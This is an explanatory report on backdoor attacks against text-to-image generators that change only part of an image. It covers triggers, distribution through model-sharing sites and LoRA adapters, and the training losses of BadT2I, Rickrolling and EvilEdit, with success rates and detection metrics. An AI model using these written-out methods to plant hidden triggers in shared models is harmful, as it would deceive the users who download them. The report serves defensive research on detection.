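# Backdoor attacks on text-to-image generators that alter only part of an image's content

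## How text-to-image generators work and how a backdoor gets into one

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. People use these models for art, online shops and character design. Many are free to download, and users share modified versions on public websites.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. In a text-to-image generator, the condition is usually that the prompt contains a trigger, which can be a character, word, phrase or meaning. The generator produces ordinary pictures unless the trigger is present, in which case the picture shows whatever the attacker built in. Some backdoors produce nearly the same picture every time they are triggered. Others change one element, such as an animal, a logo or the painting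 style, while everything else still follows the prompt, and these are much harder to detect.

### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on these attacks uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. "Latent" refers to a compressed form of the image. An encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, and a decoder restores the picture from the grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, one of several factors that Rombach and colleagues tried, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. Composing the image on the grid takes far less computation than composing it in pixels.

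*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) includes the example prompt "a dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder then converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which depends on both the token and the words around it.

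Generation starts from a latent grid of random noise. A denoising network, the U-Net, receives the noisy grid, the number of the current step and the embeddings of the prompt, and estimates the noise in the grid. The program removes part of the estimated noise and feeds the result back in for the next step. Rombach and colleagues cite earlier work that used between 25 and 1,000 steps. Rough shapes appear first, then details. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

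The U-Net learns to do this from captioned images. During training, the developers add known noise ε to the latent form of an image and adjust the network to reduce the error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where z_t is the noisy grid at step t, c is the embedded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The formula includes no check that the caption matches the image, so if images of cats are captioned "dog", the network will learn to draw cats for "dog".

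The words of the prompt influence the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. In each of these layers, every position in the grid produces a query vector Q, and every token of the prompt produces a key vector K and a value vector V. The layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ gives each position a score for each token. The softmax function turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and the position then receives a mixture of the value vectors in those proportions. Where the dog is taking shape, the token "dog" should carry a large weight. Laid out over the grid, the weights for one token form an attention map, which a defender with access to the model can read. An attacker with the same access can edit the matrices that produce the keys and values, and so change what a single word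 contributes to the picture.

The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise differs. One run might produce a brown dog with a red umbrella, and another a white dog seen from above. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in *UFID* that even a small change to the starting noise can alter a clean model's output considerably. Most software lets the user repeat a run exactly by fixing the noise with a number called the seed. The prompt determines some features of the image, while the rest, such as the breed of the dog or the weather, depend on the noise and the model's tendencies. A defender therefore has no single correct picture to compare against. An error does not prove an attack either, because ordinary generators also draw objects that nobody asked for, which Gu (2024) classes as a form of hallucination in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*.

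### What the attacker wants

Poisoning attacks corrupt a model through its training data or by altering the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. Its inventors added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen.

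The attacker of a text-to-image generator chooses a backdoor target, which is the change that should appear in the image when the trigger is present. In a classifier, the target is a wrong label, and there are many more possible changes to an image than there are labels in a classifier.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states two requirements for the attacker. A prompt without the trigger must still produce an image that matches it ("usability"), and a prompt with the trigger must produce the attacker's chosen behaviour ("specificity"). *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for ordinary prompts, defined by reference to the distribution of images from a benign or "clean" model, which is the same generator without the backdoor. The stricter version matters because a generator could follow every ordinary prompt exactly and still differ from the clean model in the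 features that prompts leave open.

The choice of trigger depends on who is supposed to type it. An attacker who wants to keep the hidden behaviour for private use can choose a rare token, which ordinary users will almost never enter by accident, while an everyday word is better for getting strangers to set off the backdoor unknowingly. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built both a secret key that unlocks prohibited images and a trigger that adds a company's logo to the picture when the prompt includes a common concept such as "sports". They also measured how often the hidden behaviour appeared when it should not, because accidental activations would give the attacker away.

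### How a backdoored generator reaches a victim

Training a text-to-image model from scratch is too expensive for most users, so they start from a model that somebody else has published. In one scenario described by Zhai and colleagues, an attacker releases a backdoored model as clean, and the victim downloads it and trains it a little further on private data. The attacker may have tampered with only one component. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many users download ready-made text encoders from the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. Someone who has downloaded a full model can examine its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), record its internal signals and run any prompt through it. They usually can't get the training data, and in many cases they can't get a clean copy of the model for comparison either.

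An adapter is a small add-on file that modifies an existing model and is easier to share than a full model. The most popular kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and adds a correction, so that the layer uses W + αBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and α is a strength that the user can set. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the adapter stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Chen and colleagues put typical file sizes at 2 to 200 megabytes and cite a case study in which Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 Hugging Face analysis in which more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were based on LoRA.

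An adapter is enough to carry a backdoor on its own: the attack in *When LoRA Betrays* freezes the base model and trains only the add-on. Users also merge adapters and upload the results, which can spread a hidden behaviour to files whose makers know nothing of it. The sharing sites offer little protection. As Chen and colleagues describe their defences, Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib moderate the preview images and may look for copies of popular files, but they have no tools to search the weights for hidden functions. (The vocabulary is a trap here. On Civitai a "trigger word" is normally just the advertised word that calls up an adapter's style or character.)

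For a defender, though, the adapter has one advantage over the full model. It contains only the change its maker introduced, so the defender doesn't have to separate that change from the original weights. Liu and Zhang assume that the defender has the adapter, the base model, the tokenizer and a collection of harmless adapters that show what normal changes look like. With a full model, a defender can get the same kind of difference by subtracting the original weights, if the matching clean model is available.

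An attacker who controls neither the model nor the training can still plant misleading pictures and captions where others will collect them as training data. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical for most attackers to manipulate massive public datasets. Victims can also inspect the most in this kind of attack, because they have the data, the training process and the finished weights. The natural defence is to clean the data. Vassilev and colleagues report, mainly from work on classifiers, that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse when the poisoning is stealthy.

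A victim can outsource training by hiring a company or renting a cloud platform. Zhai and colleagues assume that an attacker there controls the whole training process but does not know which data the victim will use for testing. The victim can inspect the delivered weights but has little way to confirm how the contractor produced them. Vassilev and colleagues name the randomness in training as one reason formal verification is difficult.

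On a hosted service, the user never receives the model. Guan and colleagues assume that the defender has only the prompts and the resulting images, not the weights or training data. Such a defender can still send altered versions of a suspicious prompt and compare the results, though every extra image takes time. Detection under these conditions is called black-box detection. White-box detection also uses the model's weights or internal signals. Detectors of either kind can judge each prompt as it arrives or audit the model in advance. Those that judge prompts can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

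It is unclear whether attackers already use any of these routes against image generators. Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning incidents: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, which a downloaded image generator does not do. There seems to be no documented case of a hostile party spreading a backdoored image generator. The closest is a test by Chen and colleagues, whose poisoned adapters passed through Civitai and Liblib undetected before the researchers reported the weakness to the platforms. The lack of known cases is little reassurance when the sites do not search the weights. It also means that detectors have to be tested on attacks made in the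 laboratory. Liu and Zhang, for instance, produced all 840 of their backdoored adapters themselves.

### Comparing pictures with prompts and scoring a detector

Researchers commonly use CLIP to judge automatically whether an image fits a text. CLIP has two encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to place matching captions and pictures close together in a shared vector space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the text vector u and the image vector v, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). A higher value means a closer match, and this single number covers the whole image and the whole prompt.

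A vision-language model gives more detailed information about an image because it answers questions in words. It can list the objects in the image or answer "Does the image contain a cat?". *BlackMirror* (Li et al.) converts a yes-or-no answer into a probability by comparing the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". These models also make mistakes, which carry over to any detector that relies on them.

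Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts whose images show the backdoor target. It limits what a detector that looks only at images can achieve. If the attack works on 80% of triggered prompts, the images from the other 20% contain no target to find.

Researchers calculate a detector's performance from the number of right and wrong decisions it makes. In one test, Liu and Zhang tried NaviT2I, a white-box detector based on neuron activations, on 1,000 prompts for a generator with a backdoor that inserts a patch into the image.

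| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the trigger | 344 | 156 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 58 | 442 | 500 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flagged, which was 344 of 500, or 68.8%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flagged, which was 58 of 500, or 11.6%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, which was 344 of 402, or 85.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is 76.3% here.

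Most detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Another measure, AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and NaviT2I reached 90.1% in this test.

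Precision needs more care than the other figures because it depends on how common triggers are. Liu and Zhang used equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, as did Li and colleagues in *BlackMirror*. If only one prompt in a hundred contained the trigger, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%, or roughly seventeen false alarms for each real detection.

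## What it means to alter only part of an image

When someone triggers a partial-content backdoor, most of the image still matches the prompt, so a definition has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

### A definition

One can describe an image by its elements: the objects in it, their attributes (colour, number, age), the overall style, and the content of particular regions, such as the top-left corner. Each element varies with the starting noise, so it has a probability distribution for a given prompt. Let P_i(x) and Q_i(x) be the distributions of element i when the clean and backdoored models, respectively, receive prompt x. A simple measure of the distance d between these distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 1.

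A backdoor is partial if it meets two conditions:

- When x contains the trigger, d(P_i(x), Q_i(x)) is large for a few elements and small for the rest.
- When x does not contain the trigger, the distance is small for every element.

Suppose the clean model draws a dog in 98% of its pictures for "a dog on a bench" and a cat in 1%. With the trigger added, the backdoored model draws a dog in 30% and a cat in 69%. The distance for the animal is 0.68. If the bench is wooden in 80% of the clean model's pictures and 78% of the backdoored model's, the distance for the bench material is 0.02. A fixed-image backdoor fails the first condition because it returns the same bench in the same light every time, so almost every element takes a single value.

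The elements are not independent, though. A cat has different ears from a dog, and it would be silly to count the ears as a second change. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on diffusion models, use a formulation that avoids this problem. In slightly simplified form, the attacker wants

M_b(τ_tr(y), ε) ≈ M(τ_tar(y), ε),

where M is the clean model, M_b is the backdoored one, y is the prompt and ε is the starting noise. The function τ_tr inserts the trigger, and τ_tar edits the prompt to describe the attacker's target. The backdoored model should turn "[trigger] a dog on a bench" into the picture that the clean model would draw for "a cat on a bench" from the same noise. The cat's ears are then part of the one intended change. The edit can add words, delete them or replace them. A particular patch is hard to specify in words, so the full formula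 includes an operation that alters the finished picture using stored images.

This version also has a gap, because an edit can rewrite the entire prompt. How partial a backdoor is depends on how much of the prompt the edit leaves unchanged.

### The kinds of target

BadT2I, the set of attacks by Zhai and colleagues, includes the standard example of object replacement. The trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes. When it precedes "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", the picture should show a cat in the umbrella. The attack succeeded on 65.8% of triggered prompts. Object replacement usually requires the prompt to contain both the trigger and the object to be replaced, so a prompt with the trigger but no dog should produce an ordinary picture. *Awakening the Hydra* expresses this as (t ⊕ c_s) → c_t, where trigger t together with source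 concept c_s gives target concept c_t.

A patch attack places a small, fixed image in the picture. Zhai and colleagues used a landscape, a line drawing of a smiling face and a sign with the letter M. Each patch was 128 by 128 pixels and covered the upper-left sixteenth of a 512-by-512 picture, while the rest still followed the prompt. The M appeared for 98.8% of prompts containing the trigger. In a style attack, the trigger has the same effect as adding a phrase such as "black and white photo" to the prompt, whatever the subject. The attack worked 75.7% of the time for black and white and 60.1% for watercolour.

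An attack can also target a feature that the prompt leaves unspecified. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) built a model that tends to draw a bald president in a red tie when the prompt contains both "president" and "writing". Nothing in such a picture contradicts the prompt, so a user who compares the two will find no mistake.

Other attacks add an object or change the action in a scene. Lin and colleagues adapted existing attacks to turn "dog" into "dog and a zebra" or "three dogs", but they show only sample pictures and report no success rates. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced the action while keeping the rest of the scene's content.

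VillanDiffusion, by contrast, is a fixed-image attack, which replaces the whole image. Li and colleagues tested it with the trigger "latte". Given a prompt about a slice of cheesecake on fine china with a latte beside it, the model returns the attacker's picture instead, as it does for every other prompt with that word.

### The BackdoorDM grouping

*BlackMirror* sorts attacks into four groups: object replacement, patch, style and fixed image. The first three alter only part of the image. Li and colleagues took the grouping from BackdoorDM, a benchmark published at NeurIPS 2025, but left out its fifth group, object addition. Neither scheme has a group for unspecified features, because BackdoorDM covers only nine existing attacks and none of them targets such features.

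Other researchers divide the field differently. *Tuning Just Enough* distinguishes attacks on the whole prompt, the style, an object and an action. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) has a "partial image" group for patches but lists object replacement separately, so "partial" has a narrower meaning there than in this report.

All these schemes classify an attack by what the attacker wants to appear, not by how much of the original picture survives. Lin and colleagues measured that separately. For each triggered prompt, they had the vision-language model GPT-4o list everything the prompt mentioned apart from the backdoor target, turn the list into yes-or-no questions, and answer them from the picture. The preservation rate is the share of yes answers. The table compares it with the attack success rate, also judged by GPT-4o. The Rickrolling attack retrains the text encoder, EvilEdit changes cross-attention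 weights directly, and PaaS misuses a method for teaching a model new concepts.

| Attack | Intended change | Attack success rate | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Patch in the top-left corner | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| EvilEdit | Dog to cat | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | Dog to cat | 40.3% | 82.2% |
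| PaaS, textual inversion | Dog to cat | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Rickrolling | Dog to cat | 96.8% | 5.5% |

On ordinary prompts, the same models satisfied 83% to 86% of similar questions, so a preservation rate above 80% is about as good as the generator's normal performance. EvilEdit and all three BadT2I attacks are clearly partial by this test. The two attacks that most reliably turned the dog into a cat also destroyed most of the scene around it. Lin and colleagues suggest that patches and styles are easier targets because they don't conflict with anything in the prompt.

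The preservation rate doesn't capture changes to details the prompt didn't specify, such as the weather or the dog's breed, because its questions come from the prompt.

Rickrolling's dog-to-cat attack, with a preservation rate of 5.5%, hardly counts as object replacement. It redirects every triggered prompt to one fixed target prompt, so the umbrella disappears along with the dog. *Tuning Just Enough* treats this kind of attack as an override of the whole content, which seems right. Li and colleagues classify it as object replacement, although their own measurements show that its images are unusually uniform. Images from varied versions of a triggered prompt had an average similarity of 0.931, compared with 0.799 for harmless prompts. The corresponding figures for VillanDiffusion were 0.945 and 0.817. Success at detecting this attack is therefore not evidence that a detector can catch a partial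 change.

### What a partial-content backdoor is not

An unrequested object can be an ordinary mistake, such as the tree that the vision-language model reports in one of Li and colleagues' examples. Such a mistake tends to disappear when the prompt changes slightly, whereas the attacker's cat still appears. The clean model makes the same kind of mistake about as often, so the distance between the two models, as used in the definition, is small. A defender without a clean model can't calculate that distance and has to check instead whether the object persists across slight changes to the prompt.

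A bias learned from ordinary training data can be as stable as a backdoor. Naseh and colleagues built a backdoor that makes people look old when a prompt contains "Chinese" and "eating". The backdoored model produced an old person in 68.8% of pictures for such prompts, but the clean model already did so in 43.9%, so the backdoor added only about 25 percentage points. Someone who saw only the backdoored model's pictures couldn't separate the backdoor's effect from the existing bias.

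A deliberate bias need not be a backdoor. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes models that favour McDonald's when the prompt mentions a burger, and "extreme" versions whose output can be biased with or without a trigger. If an extreme model shows its bias regardless of the prompt, it has been manipulated but has no backdoor.

In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that an unmodified model produces something its safeguards should have stopped. A backdoor requires somebody to have changed the model beforehand. The resulting pictures may look the same. Zhai and colleagues point out that a backdoor could be used to get pornography past a filter, and *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes one that adds nudity or violence when the trigger is present. Testing the prompt on a clean copy of the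 model would distinguish the two, because a jailbreak should still work there and a backdoor trigger should have no effect.

Poisoning without a trigger is harder to distinguish from a backdoor attack. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned training data so that a model draws a cat whenever a prompt mentions a dog. They say the attack needs no trigger, and propose that artists use it to deter companies from training on their work without permission. However, in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) treat it as a backdoor with "dog" as the trigger.

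The better test of a hidden behaviour is whether users can make the same request without triggering it. A user who asks the backdoored BadT2I model for a dog should get one if the prompt lacks the invisible character. Users of a model poisoned with Nightshade have no reliable way to get a dog, so the attack is better described as damage to the concept of a dog than as a hidden behaviour. The distinction matters less for detection methods that compare prompts with images, because both attacks produce a cat in place of a dog.

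### Hard cases

A change to black and white counts as partial even though it alters nearly every pixel, because the definition counts elements and the style is one element. BadT2I's style attack preserved 90.7% of the other content, more than any of the object replacements did. The objects do lose their colours, so a prompt for a red umbrella will no longer produce one. Lin and colleagues leave colour out of the preservation questions for this target, just as one would leave out the cat's ears. Their definition of a patch similarly includes a faded pattern laid over the whole picture.

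It is also unclear how far a target extends to related words. Zhai and colleagues selected the training examples for their dog-to-cat attack by the words "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats". When they prompted the trained model with the trigger and "puppy", a word not used in that training, it generated a kitten. The backdoor therefore applied to the meaning as well as the word. The change was still partial, because the species changed but the animal remained young. Zhai and colleagues present this as a visual example and do not report how often it happens.

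Shan and colleagues measured how far such a change spreads, although for poisoning without a trigger. They poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with 100 samples, then prompted the model for other concepts at increasing distances from it in the text encoder's embedding space. The share of wrong pictures was 85% for the poisoned concept and 76% for its closest neighbours. It fell to 69% and then 22% further out, and to 5% for distant concepts, which is no worse than the error rate of clean models. With 300 samples, the 22% rose to 55%. If backdoors spread in the same way, the source object covers a range of related concepts, with the effect weakening as they become less similar, rather than a fixed list of words.

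Part of a trigger can also be enough to activate a backdoor. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" to trigger a patch, the patch appeared even for prompts that contained only some of those words. They fixed this by training the model to produce normal pictures for such prompts.

Chen and Zhu found a more serious problem, in which a backdoor damages images generated from prompts that contain no part of the trigger. They used Rickrolling to retrain only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger character would produce black-and-white pictures. They then combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo" to make 120 prompts that asked for the target style without the trigger. Another 120 prompts paired the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "photo". The clean and backdoored models generated images for each prompt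 from the same random seeds.

The first measure was the drift of a prompt's embedding, 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x)), where f_clean and f_bd are the clean and backdoored text encoders. Average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor whose target was a blurry style and 1.50 for one whose target was a dog.

The second measure was the change in CLIP similarity between prompt and picture, measured with a separate, clean CLIP model. Similarity barely changed for the neutral prompts, but for the black-and-white prompts it fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of a typical score. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). Surprisingly, a model with a hidden black-and-white backdoor became worse at producing black-and-white pictures on request, and drew "a black and white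 photo of a cat" in colour.

Chen and Zhu's explanation starts from the two demands that the attacker's training makes on the encoder. It must move triggered prompts to the target's position in the embedding space while keeping ordinary prompts where they were. If Δf(x) = f_bd(x) − f_clean(x) is the drift of prompt x, then for a prompt at a small distance δ from the target x₀,

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J(x₀)δ,

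where the matrix J describes how quickly the drift changes around the target. They argue that the target itself hardly moves but that J is large, so its neighbours get pushed aside. Their measurements do show greater sensitivity around the target style than around neutral prompts. The account fits "grayscale photo" better than it fits their own leading example, which names the target style almost word for word.

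The evidence is good for styles and weak for objects. The backdoor with a dog as its target caused no significant fall in CLIP similarity (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that it still severely harms the worst-affected prompts, but their figures hardly support this. At the 5th percentile, dog-related prompts lost 0.026 and unrelated ones 0.023, and at the 1st percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Even for styles, the 120 prompts reuse 20 subjects and six near-synonyms, so they are not independent tests. The damage also depends on the method of attack. When Chen and Zhu used textual inversion, which trains only the embedding of one new token, the black-and-white prompts showed almost no damage.

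Strictly speaking, the Rickrolling-style backdoor breaks the second condition of the definition, because the images for some prompts without the trigger change too. It should still count as a backdoor, since the images changed much more when the trigger was present. The condition should instead require the change to be much weaker without the trigger than with it.

This side effect could help a defender who does not know the trigger. The defender could ask a suspect model for many different styles and see which ones it fails to produce. A model that passes this test could still contain an attack like BadT2I, which alters the U-Net. Chen and Zhu left attacks of that kind for future work.

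## How a partial change is put into a model

BadT2I changes the U-Net but not the text encoder. Zhai and colleagues wanted the model to draw a cat when the prompt said "dog" and the trigger was present, but otherwise to follow the prompt. They trained the U-Net to imitate an unmodified copy of itself that was given a slightly different prompt.

### The two losses in BadT2I

For the dog-to-cat backdoor, Zhai and colleagues took a small set of captioned cat pictures. They left the pictures as they were and rewrote the captions, so that "a cat sits in an umbrella" would become "[trigger] a dog sits in an umbrella". The first part of the training objective is

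L_backdoor = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_dog+trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_cat)‖².

In the loss, z_t is the latent form of a cat picture with noise added up to step t. The network under attack is ε_θ, with trainable weights θ, and ε̂ is a frozen copy of the clean network. Both receive the same noisy picture and estimate the noise in it. The clean copy gets the original caption, embedded as c_cat, and the attacked network gets the rewritten one, embedded as c_dog+trigger. E is the average over pictures, steps and random noise. The loss is zero when the attacked network's noise estimates with the triggered dog caption match the clean copy's estimates with the cat caption.

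The second part uses pictures of dogs with their ordinary captions:

L_clean = E ‖ε_θ(z′_t, t, c_dog) − ε̂(z′_t, t, c_dog)‖².

Here z′_t is a noisy dog picture and c_dog is the embedding of its caption, without the trigger. Both networks get the same caption, so this loss penalises any departure from the clean model's behaviour. Training minimises λ·L_backdoor + (1 − λ)·L_clean, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between making the attack work and keeping it hidden.

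The rest of the picture is preserved because the two captions in L_backdoor differ only in the animal and the trigger. The clean copy's estimate reflects the word "umbrella", so the attacked network can match it only if that word keeps its usual effect. The results also keep varying with the starting noise, because the network has learned to respond to one prompt as it would to another, rather than memorising a picture. Training a fixed-image backdoor instead pairs every triggered prompt with the same picture, which pushes the network to ignore everything in the prompt except the trigger.

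Zhai and colleagues compared the network's noise estimate with the clean copy's estimate. Ordinary diffusion training would compare it with the noise actually added, but the network might then have overfitted to those few cat pictures. Matching the clean copy's estimate teaches the network the clean model's general representation of a cat.

Neither loss covers prompts that contain the trigger but no dog, so this training doesn't teach the network to draw ordinary pictures for such prompts.

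The style attack works the same way, except that the clean copy receives the caption with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added. Patches need a different first loss, since no caption describes a particular arrangement of pixels. Zhai and colleagues pasted the patch into ordinary pictures, added the trigger to the captions and trained the network in the usual way, with the true noise ε as the correct answer:

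L_patch = E ‖ε_θ(z_patch,t, t, c_trigger) − ε‖²,

where z_patch,t is a noisy picture with the patch in its corner and c_trigger is the embedding of its caption with the trigger. The patch is the only thing these pictures have in common. Everything else in them differs and still matches the captions, so the network has no reason to stop following the prompt outside the corner.

The term that trains the model to imitate the clean one helped the attack work as well as hiding it. Zhai and colleagues compared their patch attack with plain poisoning, which mixes patched pictures into the training data and has no such term. Plain poisoning reproduced the patch less accurately and damaged ordinary images more at every setting they tried.

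### What BadT2I achieved in 2023

Zhai and colleagues tested eight targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version. They judged success with image classifiers trained for each kind of target. They measured image quality on 10,000 prompts without the trigger, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better, and the clean model scored 12.97.

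| Target | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: smiling face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object: dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style: black and white | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style: watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style: oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

Every backdoored model's FID was within half a point of the clean model's, so a user who checked only general image quality would find nothing wrong. But FID is a weak test of whether a backdoor is hidden. If a backdoor damaged the images for only a few kinds of prompt, as Rickrolling's black-and-white backdoor did in Chen and Zhu's experiments, FID measured over 10,000 varied prompts would barely change.

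The measured success rates for objects vary widely between papers. Lin and colleagues measured a rate for BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack about 25 points lower than the one in the table. *When LoRA Betrays* reports a rate of 75.2% for using BadT2I to replace cars with cats, dogs and planes.

Patch attacks worked well in both Zhai and colleagues' tests and Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The patch attack levelled off after about a quarter of the training that the object and style attacks needed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that text-to-image models learn pixel information faster than meaning.

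One likely reason is that a patch puts the same pixels in the same corner whatever the prompt, so the network only has to memorise one small image. The complexity of that image makes little difference, since the detailed landscape succeeded more often than the line-drawn face. In contrast, a cat has to fit the pose, the lighting and the umbrella, and it also conflicts with the word "dog" in the prompt.

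Zhai and colleagues trained the object backdoors on far fewer pictures than the patch backdoors, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the style backdoors were trained on the same large collection as the patches and were still slower and less reliable.

One disadvantage of patches for the attacker is that training well past the point where the attack worked slightly worsened ordinary images, which did not happen with the object and style backdoors. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the pasted pixels change what the model has learned about how images generally look.

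They also mapped the trigger's cross-attention weights for the prompt "[trigger] A dog runs across the field". In each case, the trigger's attention fell on the part of the image that had to change. This was the corner where the patch appears for the patch backdoor, the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog, for the dog-to-cat backdoor, and the whole image for the style backdoor. These examples come from a single prompt, so they don't establish how regular the pattern is.

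Victims often train a downloaded model further, but the backdoor can survive this. When Zhai and colleagues tested the landscape patch, the corner of the triggered images still closely matched the intended patch after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, with a mean squared error of 0.068. Ordinary captions almost never contain the trigger, an invisible character, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the network to ignore it. The backdoor disappeared soon after they began putting the trigger at the start of captions for normal pictures, and faded more slowly when they put it at random positions. They tested only this one patch, and object and style backdoors, which the network learned less readily, might not last as long.

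### Other places to store the change

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, had already trained a backdoored network to imitate a clean copy, but they did it with the text encoder and left the U-Net untouched. Their backdoor loss is the average over many prompts v of

d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ trigger)),

where E is the clean encoder, Ẽ is the poisoned one, v ⊕ trigger is the prompt with the trigger inserted, y is a target text, and d measures how far apart the two embeddings are. A second loss keeps the two encoders in agreement on prompts without the trigger.

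If y is the user's own prompt with one word exchanged for the attacker's, the trigger changes only the thing that word names. The trigger replaces the whole scene if y is the same sentence for every prompt. Struppek and colleagues built both kinds of backdoor. The dog-to-cat version in BackdoorDM uses a fixed sentence.

Struppek and colleagues considered a simple success rate a poor fit for this kind of attack and relied on similarity scores and sample pictures. The partial attack sometimes failed on subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities. It is also limited because a clean U-Net can generate only what an embedding can convey. An embedding can convey "black and white" or "cat", but probably not an exact patch in an exact corner. Struppek and colleagues point out that the same method can make a model safer, for example by mapping words for nudity to an empty text.

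An attacker can also make the change in the cross-attention layers by editing the matrices W_k and W_v, which turn the embedded prompt c into keys W_k c and values W_v c. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that editing these matrices can change a concept or a style without spoiling image quality.

EvilEdit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, turns such an edit into a backdoor. According to *Awakening the Hydra*, it needs no training and no data, because a formula gives the new matrices directly. The aim is that

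W′_k c_trigger ≈ W_k c_target and W′_v c_trigger ≈ W_v c_target,

where W′ marks an edited matrix. The U-Net then receives the keys and values for "cat" when the prompt contains the trigger and "dog". The other words should pass through almost as before, which is why most of the scene survived in Lin and colleagues' test.

Its success rate is less certain. *When LoRA Betrays* reports 98.3% for replacing cars, while Lin and colleagues report 61.1% for changing dogs to cats. Because all words share the same matrices, an edit meant for one phrase can also affect others. *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack of this type, adds a constraint that protects the model's knowledge of unrelated concepts. The semantic-level attack also alters cross-attention, but its trigger is a meaning rather than a particular word.

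An attacker can also tie the change to a word or phrase that the generator learns. Personalisation methods teach a generator a new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a few pictures. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that these methods also work when the pictures don't match the text. If a phrase names a dog but the pictures show one particular cat, the model may learn to draw that cat for that phrase. The phrase can contain an invented word or consist of existing ones, and the attack modifies only one module of the generator.

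Lin and colleagues list this attack as PaaS. In *When LoRA Betrays* it succeeded 82.5% of the time. The attack is meant to change only part of the image, but the variant that Lin and colleagues tested, which learns a single new token, lost most of the surrounding scene. A likely cause is that the training has no counterpart to BadT2I's paired captions to show which features of those few pictures belong to the cat, so the new token can also encode the background and composition.

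### Adapters

MasqLoRA, the 2026 attack in *When LoRA Betrays*, hides the backdoor in an adapter that otherwise works as described. For example, an adapter for drawing cars produces good cars for "car" but a cat for "cool car".

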